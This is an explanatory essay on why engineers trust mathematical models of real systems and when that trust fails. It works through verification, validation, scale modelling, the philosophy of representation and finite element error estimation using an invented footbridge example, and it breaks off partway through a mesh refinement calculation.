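# Why engineers and scientists trust mathematical models of real systems, and when that trust fails

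## From a calculation to a claim about a real bridge

A mathematical model of a real system is a set of equations, together with assumptions about what the system consists of and what happens at its edges. People use such models to learn about the system without experimenting on it. An engineer might use one to decide how deep to make a girder, and an epidemiologist might use one to estimate how fast an infection will spread. Each calculates a result in the model and then claims that it holds for the real system. This last step is so routine in engineering that hardly anyone defends it, though a proper defence is much longer than most of the calculations.

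Engineers usually have to calculate what load a bridge can carry, because the direct way to find out is to break it, and a designer needs the answer before the bridge exists. Researchers do sometimes break old bridges. Bagge, Popescu and Elfgren, in *Failure tests on concrete bridges*, found 30 concrete bridges that had been loaded to failure since 1952, nearly all of them already due for removal. The earliest test was on a footbridge built for the Festival of Britain in London. A crane piled weights onto one span until it collapsed at about 2.5 times the design load. As far as Bagge and colleagues could tell, nobody investigated where the extra strength came from. Part of it was presumably the intended safety margin, and part may have come from better material than the designers had assumed.

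Across all the tests, the usual calculations predicted how much load the bridges could carry fairly well, but were noticeably worse at predicting how they would fail. They mostly underestimated the load, which is the safe direction. Almost a third of the tests ended in a kind of failure nobody had predicted, mainly shear (one part of the structure sliding past the next) where the engineers expected bending.

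Designers can test parts of a bridge. Under BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the general European rules for structures, they may combine tests with calculation, for instance where no adequate calculation model exists. But testing a steel sample does not test the whole bridge. Existing bridges are also weaker evidence than they seem. Alvi, a practising structural engineer, points out in *Engineering Models* (2013) that designers rarely get feedback on how well their models match the structures they have built. Safety factors also keep those structures away from the loads that would reveal a bad model.

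### The chain from the bridge to the number

Getting from a real bridge to a calculated number takes several steps, and each can introduce a different kind of error. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a study of computer models in science and engineering, starts with the physical system, then moves to a mathematical model, a computational model and finally a quantity of interest. In *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (2006), Schwer, who chaired the committee of mechanical engineers that wrote the guide, adds an idealised description between the physical system and the mathematical model.

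This section uses an invented example, a steel footbridge 20 metres long, and all its numbers are invented too. The **target system** is the real thing that someone uses a model to learn about. In this example, it is the bridge itself, with its welds, its bearings and the people on it. In design work the target does not exist yet, so engineers, unlike astronomers, can make the target fit the model. *Models in Engineering Design as Decision-Making Aids* (2022) calls designers "truth makers" because they often determine how a model relates to its target. If the finished span measures 20.2 metres, the engineer can correct the model or have the builder correct the bridge.

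The idealised description is a list of assumptions in ordinary words. It treats the footbridge as a straight, springy beam of uniform stiffness under an even, motionless load. The beam is "simply supported", meaning that each end is held up but can turn freely. The error at this step is omission, and later steps don't restore what was left out. Schwer remarks that a perfectly clamped end is easy to write down but that no laboratory has one. No real end turns perfectly freely either, because every bearing resists turning a little. The choice of supports matters because the same beam under the same load would sag only a fifth as far with both ends clamped.

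The **mathematical model** comes next. It consists of the equations, with their assumptions and boundary conditions, that the engineer takes to describe the target. For the footbridge the equation is EI·y″″ = w, where y is the sag at each point along the beam, w is the load per metre, and EI is the bending stiffness, the product of the steel's stiffness (E) and a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section (I). The boundary conditions are that y and y″ are zero at each end. Quantities such as EI are **parameters**, numbers in the model whose values someone must supply. Those values can be wrong, and so can the form of the equation. This equation comes from Bernoulli-Euler beam theory, which suits long, slender beams; a stubby beam needs a theory that allows for deformation in shear. The National Research Council adds that particular assumptions often hold over a much narrower range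 than the physical laws behind them, and the prediction holds only within the narrowest range. Newton's laws hold for a footbridge, for example, but the assumption that steel always springs back fails under a heavy enough load.

The **computational model** is the program that solves the equations approximately. A computer cannot handle infinitely many points along a beam, so the program divides the span into pieces and replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring points. Strictly speaking, it does not solve the original equations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) explains. With only four pieces, such a program gives the footbridge a midspan sag of 54.7 mm, while the exact solution is 52.1 mm. Programming mistakes can add further error.

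The final element is the **quantity of interest**, the output on which a decision depends. Accuracy in one output doesn't guarantee accuracy in another, and people go wrong by assuming it does. The National Research Council gives the example of a structural component whose maximum stress may be far more uncertain than its average stress, though both come from the same run.

### The footbridge calculation

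The footbridge is simple enough to need no program. Its span is L = 20 m, its load w = 10 kN/m (roughly the weight of a tonne on every metre) and its bending stiffness EI = 4.0 × 10⁸ N m². The sag at midspan, which engineers call the deflection, is

5wL⁴/(384EI) = (5 × 10,000 × 20⁴)/(384 × 4.0 × 10⁸) = 0.0521 m = 52.1 mm.

The bending moment at midspan, a measure of how hard the load bends the beam there and the basis for calculating the stress in the steel, is

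wL²/8 = (10,000 × 20²)/8 = 500,000 N m = 500 kN m.

The same input error can affect the sag and the moment very differently. The sag depends on the fourth power of the span and the moment on its square, so a span 1% longer than the drawing shows adds about 4% to the sag and 2% to the moment. If the stiffness is 10% lower than the engineer assumed, the sag rises to 57.9 mm but the moment stays at 500 kN m, because the formula for the moment does not include EI. Doubts about the stiffness are therefore a reason to distrust the calculated sag but not the calculated moment.

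Neither formula has a term for friction in the bearings, wind, slipping in bolted joints, cracks, or people walking. Time does not appear in the equation, so no choice of parameters will make the modeled beam bounce.

Whether an omission matters depends on the system being modeled and the question being asked. The National Research Council gives the example of a model of a ball falling from a tower that ignores air resistance. The omission hardly matters for a bowling ball but would matter for a basketball. On the footbridge, any resistance to turning at the bearings reduces the midspan sag, so a model that leaves it out slightly overestimates the sag and errs on the safe side. But a model used to predict whether the bridge will shake must include footsteps.

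### Six premises

"The bridge will safely carry its load" does not follow from "the midspan moment is 500 kN m". To get from one to the other, an engineer has to assume at least this much:

1. The reported number solves the equations to within a known error.
2. The inputs and parameters are right.
3. The model leaves out nothing that matters to the quantity of interest.
4. Premises 2 and 3 still hold in the conditions of use.
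5. The remaining error is smaller than the safety margin.
6. The people who use the result read it and apply it correctly.

"Right" in premise 2 means right to within an error that someone can state, since nobody knows a girder's stiffness exactly. The model can also leave things out if their effect stays within such an error. Even with the best parameter values and an exact solution, the model will still differ somewhat from reality, and statisticians call this difference **model discrepancy**. Premise 5 compares all the remaining errors with the safety margin, which is the difference between the strength the calculation calls for and the strength the designer provides.

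The argument needs all six premises, and strong evidence for five does not make up for a failure of the sixth. If the arithmetic and inputs are exact but the quantity that matters is vibration, premise 3 fails, and 52.1 mm is the correct answer to a different question. Even if every premise holds on opening day, premise 4 becomes false if the owner lays a heavier deck ten years later, raising the load to 12 kN/m and the moment to 600 kN m. The original calculation still contains no mistake. Premise 5 can fail through several modest errors in the same direction. If the beam can bear 1.5 times the calculated moment, it will survive an underestimate of 20%, but it may not survive several modest errors combined. The conclusion can also fail with the model unchanged, if a fabricator misreads the drawing and orders a lighter girder.

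A bridge can stand even when a premise of its calculation is false, because errors can cancel or the margin can absorb them. In that case the conclusion is true, but the calculation gave no good reason to believe it, and the next bridge designed the same way may fall. As a rough illustration, if an engineer gave each of the six premises a 95% chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The chance that the bridge stands is higher because the margin can absorb the errors from false premises.

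When calculated strength disagreed with the strength measured in failure tests, Bagge and colleagues often traced the difference to geometry, supports or materials that the calculation had represented inaccurately, which concerns premises 2 and 3. They also warn that a bridge's behaviour under everyday loads may not continue at higher ones, because the response stops being proportional to the load. This concerns premise 4 again, and it means that a successful test at ordinary loads does not fully show whether the bridge would collapse under heavier ones.

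Some of the premises lie outside any calculation. CEN's *Eurocode - Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2023), the newer edition of the European rules, explicitly assumes that qualified and experienced people design the structure, that others supervise the work adequately, that the owner maintains the structure, and that its use stays within what the designer assumed. If these assumptions are false, the design rules give no assurance, even if the engineer has followed them carefully.

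### Checking, fitting and testing

Engineers gather evidence for the premises in three main ways. **Verification** is checking that the programmer has coded the equations correctly and that the program solves them accurately enough. It concerns only the mathematics and supports premise 1. **Calibration** is choosing parameter values so that the model's output fits measurements, which helps with premise 2. **Validation** is testing whether the model is accurate enough for its intended use, by comparing its output with measurements that were not used in calibration. It bears on premises 2 and 3 together. Some philosophers and scientists object to the word "validation" because it suggests that the model has been certified as true. *Concepts of Model Verification and Validation* (Thacker, Doebling and colleagues, 2004) makes the weaker claim that the process can provide evidence that a model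 is accurate enough for a particular use, but cannot prove it correct for every case.

The National Research Council illustrates verification, calibration and validation with a bowling ball dropped from a tower. The tower is 60 metres high, but the goal is to predict how long the ball would take to fall 100 metres. The model has one unknown parameter, the acceleration due to gravity, which the council treats as known only to lie between 8 and 12 m/s². Comparing the program's drop times with the exact formula is verification. Timing drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres and using the times to narrow the range for gravity is calibration. Predicting the drop from 60 metres and then timing it is validation. The prediction agrees well with the measurement, but the 100-metre drop is still outside the range of the data. A model's **domain of validity** is the range of conditions over which there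 is evidence that it is accurate enough, and the committee acknowledges that confidence outside it is hard to quantify, even in this simple example.

Calibration and validation are the pair that people most often confuse, because both involve comparing a model with measurements. Schwer calls calibration perhaps the most misunderstood and most abused way of revising a model. An analyst who adjusts a model until it matches the test data has calibrated the model but not validated it. A good fit can also hide **underdetermination**, where different models fit the same data equally well. For example, a stiff beam on free bearings and a softer beam on stiff bearings can sag by the same amount, so an engineer can't tell from the sag alone which of them the real bridge has.

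None of this requires the model to resemble the bridge closely. **Fidelity** is how accurately and completely a model represents its target, though philosophers dispute what counts as resemblance. A model can have low fidelity and still have **adequacy for purpose**, which means that a given user, using it in a given way and setting, is very likely to achieve a given goal with it. A textbook chapter from TU Delft's *Verification, Calibration and Validation* compares a single mass on a spring with a detailed computer model of a tower. The mass on a spring looks nothing like a tower, but it is enough to find the frequency at which the tower naturally sways, though not the shape the tower takes as it sways.

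More detail can even make a model worse because, as Alvi notes, a more complex model has more things that can go wrong. An engineer choosing a first girder size may well be better served by the one-line footbridge formula than by a program with a hundred thousand elements, because she can check every term by hand. But she can't use the formula to decide whether a crowd will set the deck bouncing, however precisely she calculates the result.

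## What makes a model similar enough to its target

When an engineer calculates that a beam sags by 52.1 mm, her result is about an equation. She needs a reason to apply it to a real bridge, and the usual reason is that the bridge is like the beam the equation describes. Philosophers use the term "surrogative reasoning" for studying one thing to draw conclusions about another, as doctors do with X-rays and forecasters do with weather maps. But any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so likeness alone can't justify the conclusion.

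### Sorting the likenesses

In the 1960s Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, sorted the features of a model and its target into three groups, partly using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The **positive analogy** is what people already know the two have in common. The **negative analogy** is what people know to be different. The **neutral analogy** is everything in the model for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The footbridge model has features of each kind:

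| In the beam model | On the real footbridge | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The supports are 20 m apart | The same, to within the surveyor's error | Positive |
| Twice the load gives twice the sag | True of steel at ordinary loads | Positive |
| The ends turn freely | The bearings resist turning a little | Negative |
| The stiffness is the same all along | Welds and joints make it vary | Negative |
| The load never moves | People walk about | Negative |
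| Midspan sags 52.1 mm under 10 kN/m | Unknown until someone measures it | Neutral |
| The beam springs back fully when unloaded | Unknown, since bolts may slip | Neutral |

The calculated sag belongs to the neutral analogy until a load test moves it into the positive or the negative one. A model with many differences in its negative analogy can still be good enough, since some of them, like the stiff bearings, make the calculation err on the safe side and others hardly affect the sag.

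The number of likenesses is a poor guide to how far to trust an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets may well have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses Reid's argument to illustrate Hesse's table, which has one column for each thing compared. She called the likenesses between the columns horizontal relations, and the connections among features within a column vertical relations. Reid listed several horizontal relations, but he had no good reason to think that moons or rotation bring about life. The beam and the bridge have fewer likenesses, but mechanics connects load, span and stiffness to sag, so if the bridge shares the first three with the beam, there is reason to expect it to share the fourth.

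John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion, unless we know it is irrelevant. An engineer can apply that exception only if she already knows what affects the sag. According to the same encyclopedia entry, there is not even a plausible candidate for a general rule of valid analogical inference.

### Representing the bridge, and representing it accurately

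A drawing that wrongly shows the footbridge as 25 metres long is still a drawing of that footbridge. So what makes something a model of the bridge must differ from what makes it an accurate model. Poznic (2017), in *Models in Science and Engineering*, treats these as separate questions and reports that this is now standard in the philosophy of science.

So "M represents T" has to allow for misrepresentation. It also has a direction, since the equation can represent the bridge without the bridge representing the equation. The philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen think that deciding that M represents T is enough to make it so. On their view, a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone at the dinner table stipulates that it does. This allows for misrepresentation and gets the direction right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) objects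 that it doesn't explain how anyone could use the salt shaker to learn about Madagascar. More ambitious accounts try to explain the learning as well.

One answer is that the model and its target share a structure. A structure, in the mathematical sense, is a set of objects and the relations among them, with every other detail removed. Two structures are **isomorphic** if one can pair their objects one to one so that a relation holds among objects in the first exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the second. For the footbridge, one could pair each point on the beam with the slice of bridge at the same distance from the left-hand bearing. If one point sags more than another exactly when its slice sags more than the other point's slice, the pairing preserves that relation. This explains why a result proved in the model should carry over to the bridge, and why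 mathematics is useful at all.

Isomorphism is a poor definition of representation. It runs both ways, so the bridge would also represent the equation. It also rules out misrepresentation. If the left bearing has rusted and the right one has not, the point of greatest sag moves off centre and the pairing no longer preserves the relation. The beam equation would then not count as a model of the bridge at all, when it is plainly a slightly wrong one. Defenders have proposed looser mappings, some of which leave certain relations undefined, but these handle what a model omits better than what it distorts. Another problem is that a bridge is a physical object, not a set of objects and relations. Somebody has to describe it as a structure before the equation can be isomorphic to it, and different descriptions give different structures. In engineering this is the idealisation step, where many things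 can be left out.

Similarity seems less demanding, since a bridge with a rusty bearing can still be similar to the beam, but it demands too little. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any two things are similar in some respect, so if similarity were enough for representation, everything would represent everything else. He also noted that similarity normally runs both ways and that everything is similar to itself, while few things represent themselves. Counting only relevant similarities does not solve this. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, and although the likeness is clearly relevant, the ant has not drawn Churchill.

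In Ronald Giere's answer, a person uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose by hypothesizing that the two are similar in stated respects and to stated degrees. For the footbridge, an engineer might hypothesize that the bridge's midspan sag under an even load is within 10% of the beam's. This deals with Goodman's charge because the hypothesis names the respects that count. It supplies a direction because the engineer uses the beam to make a claim about the bridge, and it allows for misrepresentation because the hypothesis can be false. Defenders of isomorphism have since revised their account in much the same way.

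The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a drawback of this repair. If the user's intention makes the model a model of this bridge, similarity no longer explains what the model represents. It becomes a standard for judging whether the model is accurate. This is no great loss for an engineer, because she makes the equation a model of the footbridge by deciding to use it as one, and everything she needs evidence for is in the hypothesis.

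Michael Weisberg tried to say how similar a model is by weighing features, adapting a theory from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In simplified form,

similarity = shared ÷ (shared + only in the model + only in the target),

where each term is the total weight of the features in that group. Suppose the engineer gives a weight of 3 each to span, load and stiffness, which the beam and bridge share, and 1 to bearing friction, which only the bridge has. The score for predicting sag is 9/10, or 0.9. For predicting vibration she might add footsteps, with a weight of 6, as something else only the bridge has, and the score falls to 9/16, or about 0.56. The bridge and the beam are the same in both sums. If she also weighted the model's extra features differently from the target's, the similarity of beam to bridge could differ from that of bridge to beam, which answers part of Goodman's complaint about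 symmetry.

However, she can't choose the weights sensibly without already knowing what affects the sag, so the formula organises her knowledge of the bridge without adding to it. Wendy Parker, a philosopher who works mainly on climate models, has pointed out that counting shared features also works poorly when model and target have nearly the same feature. If the sag is 52.1 mm in the model and 50 mm in the real bridge, the two strictly don't share that feature, and a small error counts the same as a large one unless someone specifies a tolerance.

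Mauricio Suárez's inferential account of representation does not rely on resemblance, so Goodman's charge against resemblance does not apply to it. On this account, A represents B only if A's "representational force" is B, which means roughly that competent users take A to point to B, and only if A allows them to draw specific inferences about B. The first condition explains why representation runs from A to B. The second allows for misrepresentation, because some of the inferences may be false. But Suárez offers these only as necessary conditions and deliberately chooses not to say why they hold, so his account does not explain why calculations about beams lead to good inferences about bridges when calculations about salt shakers would not.

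Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have tried to fill that gap by listing what justifies such an inference. The conclusion must answer a relevant question about the target and follow from the model. The user must have interpreted the parts of the model appropriately, and the model's values must have come from measurements of the target. Nothing else that is known may defeat the inference. Engineers will recognise most of these conditions, but the one about measurement is hard to apply in design work, where the values have to come from steel samples and earlier bridges instead.

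These philosophers have identified a claim that the user makes and that can turn out false, but not a kind of likeness that makes a model trustworthy by itself. Users don't always want accuracy, either. A model with perfectly free ends may be adequate for an engineer's purpose precisely because it overstates the sag.

### One equation, two systems

If any analogy deserved trust for its form alone, it would be one in which two systems obey exactly the same equation. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys

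m·x″ + k·x = 0,

where x is the distance of the mass from its resting position. A circuit that consists of a coil and a capacitor obeys

L·q″ + q/C = 0,

where q is the charge on the capacitor, C its capacitance and L the inductance of the coil (not a span). Replace m with L, k with 1/C and x with q, and the first equation becomes the second. A mass of 1 kg on a spring of 100 N/m oscillates at √(k/m) = 10 radians per second, or once every 0.63 seconds. A coil of 1 henry with a capacitor of 0.01 farads oscillates at 1/√(LC), which is also 10 radians per second. So an engineer could find the period of the spring by timing the circuit and never touch the spring.

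Carl Hempel called this kind of analogy nomic isomorphism, meaning that the laws of two systems have the same mathematical form. The equations for an ideal fluid match those for a twisted bar, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring the flow of water through pipes. The inference is as strong as a deduction within the limits of the idealisation.

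The two equations match exactly, but the spring and the circuit follow them only within those limits. If someone pulls the spring too far, the wire stays stretched and k is no longer constant, while the circuit goes on oscillating at 10 radians per second. If the coil has an iron core, a strong current will saturate the iron and change L, with no effect on the spring. Friction drains energy from the spring and resistance drains it from the circuit, and the two losses need not match. So "the spring obeys the first equation" and "the circuit obeys the second" are separate claims, and each needs its own measurements, because an experiment on the circuit gives no evidence about the spring wire.

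### Scale models and dynamic similarity

Engineers use a stricter kind of analogy than a shared equation, called **dynamic similarity**. A scale model is dynamically similar to its target if it has the same shape and the forces at every point are in the same proportions to one another as at the corresponding point of the target. Checking every point would be impractical, but matching a few numbers that have no units is usually enough.

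The Buckingham pi theorem, which takes its name from the American physicist Edgar Buckingham, tells them how many. If a physical law relates n quantities whose units involve k independent dimensions, one can rewrite it as a relation among n − k dimensionless groups. The sag of the footbridge involves four quantities, namely the sag y, the load per metre w, the span L and the bending stiffness EI. Their units involve only force and length, so there are 4 − 2 = 2 groups, and one choice is y/L and wL³/EI. It follows that y/L depends on wL³/EI and on nothing else, even for someone who has never seen the formula for the sag. On the footbridge

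wL³/EI = (10,000 × 20³)/(4.0 × 10⁸) = 0.2.

Any simply supported, evenly loaded beam for which this number is 0.2 sags by about 0.0026 of its span. A 1:50 model is 0.4 m long, so it should sag by 1.04 mm. If the builder uses the same steel and scales every dimension of the cross-section, the model's EI is 64 N m², and it needs a load of 200 N/m, or about 8 kg spread along the beam, to bring the number to 0.2.

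A scale model can look exactly like a bridge and still behave differently. For a 1:50 model to behave like the real bridge, its load per metre has to be 50 times smaller, but its own weight per metre is 50² = 2,500 times smaller. If the bridge carried only its own weight, an exact steel replica would carry only a fiftieth of the load it needs and would seem far stronger than the bridge. The builder has to hang extra weights on the model to correct this, even though they make it look less like the bridge.

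The theorem also applies only to the quantities that someone lists. An engineer who studies a bridge in wind but omits its mass and damping will still get a neat set of groups, but it will leave out the kind of motion that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. Dimensional analysis cannot check the third premise, that nothing important is missing.

Water makes things harder. Suppose that one of the footbridge's supports stands in a river, that it is b = 1 m wide, and that in a flood the water passes it at U = 2 m/s. The force F on the support depends on U, b, the density of water ρ, its viscosity μ and gravity g. That makes six quantities in three dimensions (mass, length and time), and so three groups:

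- F/(ρU²b²), which gives the force;
- U/√(gb), the Froude number, which compares the water's inertia with gravity and governs the waves it makes;
- ρUb/μ, the Reynolds number, which compares inertia with viscosity and governs how the water swirls and separates behind the support.

If a model has the same Froude and Reynolds numbers as the real support, the first group must also be the same for both, and the engineer can calculate the real force from the force on the model.

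At a scale of 1:50, the model support is 20 mm wide. Gravity is the same in the laboratory as at the river, so to match the Froude number the water must run √50 = 7.07 times slower, at 0.283 m/s. The Reynolds number of the real support is about 2,000,000. If the laboratory also uses water, the model's lower speed and smaller width reduce that number by a factor of 7.07 × 50 = 354, to about 5,700. Matching the Reynolds number instead would take water moving at 100 m/s, which would make the Froude number far too high. Matching both would take a liquid with a ratio of viscosity to density 354 times lower than water's, and mercury's is only about nine times lower.

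So the model cannot have full dynamic similarity, and to trust it, engineers need a reason to think the mismatch in Reynolds number doesn't matter. If the support has sharp corners, the mismatch matters little, because water separates from the surface at the corners at either Reynolds number and the drag coefficient hardly changes. It matters much more if the support is smooth and round. At the model's lower Reynolds number, water separates near the widest part of the column, while at the real column's higher one it follows the surface further round the back and leaves a narrower wake. The real column's drag coefficient may be only about half the model's, so the test would overestimate the force by a factor of two.

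Ship designers face this conflict every time they tow a model hull. William Froude, the Victorian engineer the number is named after, handled it by splitting the resistance in two. He estimated the friction on the model from tests on flat planks and subtracted it from the total. Then he scaled up the remainder, which came mostly from waves, and added the friction he had calculated for the full-size ship. The prediction depends on a physical replica, a calculation, and the assumption that friction and waves don't affect each other much.

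An engineer also has to convert the model's speed and force into the river's, multiplying the speed by 7.07 and, under Froude scaling, the force by 50³ = 125,000. A force of 0.03 newtons in the tank therefore represents 3,750 newtons in the river. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen call this kind of conversion rule a key, and they include it in their definition of what it is for a model to represent something. Their account fits scale models better than plain similarity does, because a force 125,000 times smaller than the river's does not closely resemble it.

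### A replica or a program

An engineer who distrusts the tank could simulate the river on a computer, where she can set the Reynolds number to 2,000,000. She would then have to trust the program's equations, including its approximations for eddies too small to calculate. Philosophers disagree about whether a physical experiment justifies more trust than a simulation simply because it is physical.

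Those who favour experiments over models usually point first to what an experiment is made of. Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argues that conclusions pass more easily from an experiment to the world because the two share the same stuff. Francesco Guala adds that someone can test a piece of gold without a theory of how gold works, because the piece will behave like other gold whether or not anyone understands why, whereas someone programming a simulation of gold has to specify how it works.

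Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, accepts the conclusion but thinks that sameness of material is the wrong reason for it. A tyre and a ball can both be made of rubber, yet they behave quite differently. Roush's reason is that the sample and the target belong to a kind whose members share properties that nobody has listed yet. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but lavender jadeite is the better guide to its density because the two jadeites belong to the same kind. Her claim covers only specific questions about the actual world, and it compares experiment and simulation with everything else equal.

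*Are computer simulations experiments?* (Beisbart, 2017) distinguishes simulations from experiments without relying on what either is made of. The assumptions needed to set up a simulation settle its result, because the program and its inputs together imply the output, whereas the assumptions needed to set up an experiment do not. Beisbart's example is the Michelson-Morley experiment, which physicists used in the 1880s to look for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium they thought carried light. To simulate it, a programmer would have to assume, at least implicitly, either that the Earth moves relative to the ether or that it doesn't, and the result would follow from that assumption. The result might still surprise her, since people rarely foresee everything their assumptions imply, but the simulation alone could not refute those assumptions.

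On the other side, Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe wrote in 2001 that "simulation modeling is just another form of experimentation". Their best argument is that a simulation can work like a scientific instrument. If the right formal relations hold between the physical system, its model and the computer running the program, the output carries information about the system, much as a gauge reading does. The objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation, is that hardly any real simulation meets such strict conditions, because nearly all of them idealise and approximate.

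Parker claims, more literally, that a simulation study is an experiment on a computer, because the computer is a physical object that the scientist programs and then observes. Whether the result applies to anything else depends on relevant similarity, as it does for laboratory experiments. Being made of the same material is only one way to be relevantly similar, and it often isn't possible, as with the weather. Beisbart disputes that simulations are experiments on a computer, since most people who run them observe nothing about the hardware and may not even know which machine on a network they used. His reply seems right, but it doesn't refute Parker's point about similarity. The 1:50 support illustrates that point, because the model uses real water, the same material as the river, and can still get the force wrong by a factor of two.

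Margaret Morrison argued that a particle detector's raw signals mean little until physicists have run them through models, adjusted parameters and compared values, which is also what people do with simulations. In *Models, Mathematics, and Measurement*, a review of her book, Humphreys (2016) describes her as arguing that simulation is an inextricable part of some modern experimental science. If so, anyone who dismisses simulation as mere manipulation of values would also have to dismiss a good deal of respected physics. This is a strong argument against treating simulation and experiment as rivals, but a weaker one for treating them as equals, because a detector has at some point interacted with particles. As Beisbart points out, changing a simulation's starting conditions does nothing to the target.

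Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, argues that it is a mistake to rank experiments and simulations in general. One of her examples is Richard Lenski's experiment, in which twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from a single cell, have been evolving in flasks since 1988. Biologists saw high mutation rates evolve in three of the populations and inferred that the same might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. They also saw cell size increase in sudden steps, and suggested that a similar process might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. Extending a result from these flasks to the fossil record is a much bigger leap than extending it to other bacteria. We therefore can't judge how strong either inference is just from knowing that it came from an experiment.

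Parke does accept that testing a real sample is often best when people know little about the target, which is close to the most convincing point in Guala and Roush. If the engineer worries about something nobody has thought of, such as a flaw in the way the girders are welded, she should load a full-size girder from the same workshop, because it will probably have the same flaw. A program will contain the flaw only if someone has put it there. If she trusts the equations for water but worries that a tank can't reach the right Reynolds number, a simulation may serve her better than the tank. Roush would rightly say that the fair comparison is with a full-size experiment in a flooded river, but few people who commission a footbridge will pay for one. The simulation also carries a risk that the tank doesn't, because a program can solve its equations wrongly.

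## Checking that the equations are solved correctly

The first premise is that the reported number is within a known error of the equations' exact solution. An engineer can check this for the footbridge formula in a minute with a calculator, but few real structures have such a formula. Nobody can solve the equations exactly for a girder full of bolt holes, or for a concrete wall that meets two others at an angle. Engineers use a program for these problems, and then need evidence that its answer is close to the exact solution, which they don't have.

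### Finite elements

Most structural programs use the **finite element method**. The program divides the structure into a mesh of small pieces, called elements, which join at points called nodes. Inside each element it assumes that the displacement varies in some simple way, for instance along a straight line from one node to the next. The movements of a few nodes then describe everything the element can do, and the program can calculate how strongly the element resists them. Finally it requires the forces at every node to balance, which gives one large set of simultaneous equations,

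K·u = F,

where F lists the loads on the nodes, u lists their unknown displacements, and K describes how stiffly the elements connect them. The program solves for u and works back from the displacements to the stresses in each element.

The error comes from the assumption about displacement. A real beam bends in a smooth curve, which a chain of simple elements can't follow exactly. Because the elements can't deform in all the ways the beam can, the mesh is usually too stiff and sags too little. Using smaller elements, or elements that let displacement vary in more complex ways, reduces the error. The University of Alberta's *Finite Element Analysis*, an open course text, describes triangular elements as convenient for irregular shapes but crude, and suggests either a very fine mesh or triangles in which the displacement varies quadratically. Stresses are usually less accurate than displacements,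 because the program calculates them from the slope of the displacement, and an approximate curve can pass close to the right points while its slope is far off.

The shape of the elements also affects accuracy. In lecture notes from the University of Oslo, a four-sided element counts as undistorted if it is rectangular and any extra nodes are evenly spaced along straight sides. Programs typically define an element's behaviour on a square and map that square onto the element's actual shape. Stretching the square into a rectangle does little harm, but skewing it can make the element much worse at representing bending. Complicated structures nearly always need some skewed elements, because rectangles can't fill a triangular corner.

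### Testing the program

A wrong answer can come from a mistake in the program or from a correct program running on too coarse a mesh. Engineers look for programming mistakes through **code verification**, in which they compare the program's output with an answer they already know. They use **solution verification** to estimate how far off a particular run is, for example because of a coarse mesh, when they don't know the correct answer. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, prefer to call solution verification "numerical error estimation", which describes the work better.

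Known answers are scarce, and they mostly belong to simple problems that use little of the program. The method of manufactured solutions gets round this by choosing the answer first and working out the problem afterwards. For the footbridge equation, EI·y″″ = w, the steps are:

1. Choose a formula for the sag. One that suits the supports is y = 0.05 × sin(πx/L) metres, which gives 50 mm at midspan.
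2. Put the formula into the equation to find the load that would cause this sag. Differentiating four times gives w = EI × 0.05 × (π/L)⁴ × sin(πx/L), a load that rises from zero at the ends to 12.2 kN/m at midspan.
3. Give the program this load, with the usual span, stiffness and boundary conditions.
4. Run it on several meshes and compare each result with the chosen formula.
5. Check that the error shrinks as fast as the theory of the method predicts.

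The simple program that got 54.7 mm for the footbridge with four pieces can be tested on this problem. With 4, 8 and 16 pieces, it gives midspan sags of 55.4, 51.3 and 50.3 mm, with errors of 5.4, 1.3 and 0.3 mm. Halving the length of the pieces cuts the error to about a quarter, as expected for a method whose error is proportional to the square of that length.

The last step catches mistakes that the fourth step would miss. Suppose the programmer has put one support half a piece away from where it belongs. With enough pieces, the answer would still look good, and a tester who checked only that the error was small might accept it. But the error from this mistake only halves each time the piece size is halved, so the tester can detect it by seeing that the total error shrinks more slowly than it should.

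A manufactured solution doesn't have to be physically sensible. The tester can make half the bridge bend upwards if that exercises more of the program. But the solution must be complicated enough to test all the relevant code. The example above has constant stiffness, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the code that handles varying stiffness.

No number of such tests amounts to a proof. Oberkampf and colleagues think it is effectively impossible to prove that a program of this kind works correctly in general, although a single example can prove that it doesn't. They compare code verification to building a legal case. They also describe a rival view, that verification is more like proving a theorem and can be finished, as long as the tester has tried every plausible combination of options and starts again whenever someone changes the code. That is demanding for a large commercial program with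 regular releases. They also cite a survey by Hatton, who spent seven years examining more than 100 scientific programs in regular use. He concluded that the results of many packages deserve as much disbelief as those of an unconfirmed experiment.

### Refining the mesh

Solution verification usually means running the same problem on finer and finer meshes. Suppose an engineer models the footbridge with simple finite elements, then halves their length twice. Her three runs give midspan sags of 44.1, 50.1 and 51.6 mm. She wants to know, without using the formula, how far the last value is from the exact solution.

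If the meshes are fine enough, the error is roughly C·hᵖ, where h is the length of an element, C is a constant and p is the **order** of the method. That leaves three unknowns (C, p and the exact answer), and she has three results. Call them f₁, f₂ and f₃, starting from the finest mesh, and let r = 2 be the ratio between one element length and the next. The observed order is

p = ln[(f₂ − f₃)/(f₁ − f₂)]/ln r = ln(6.0/1.5)/ln 2 = 2.

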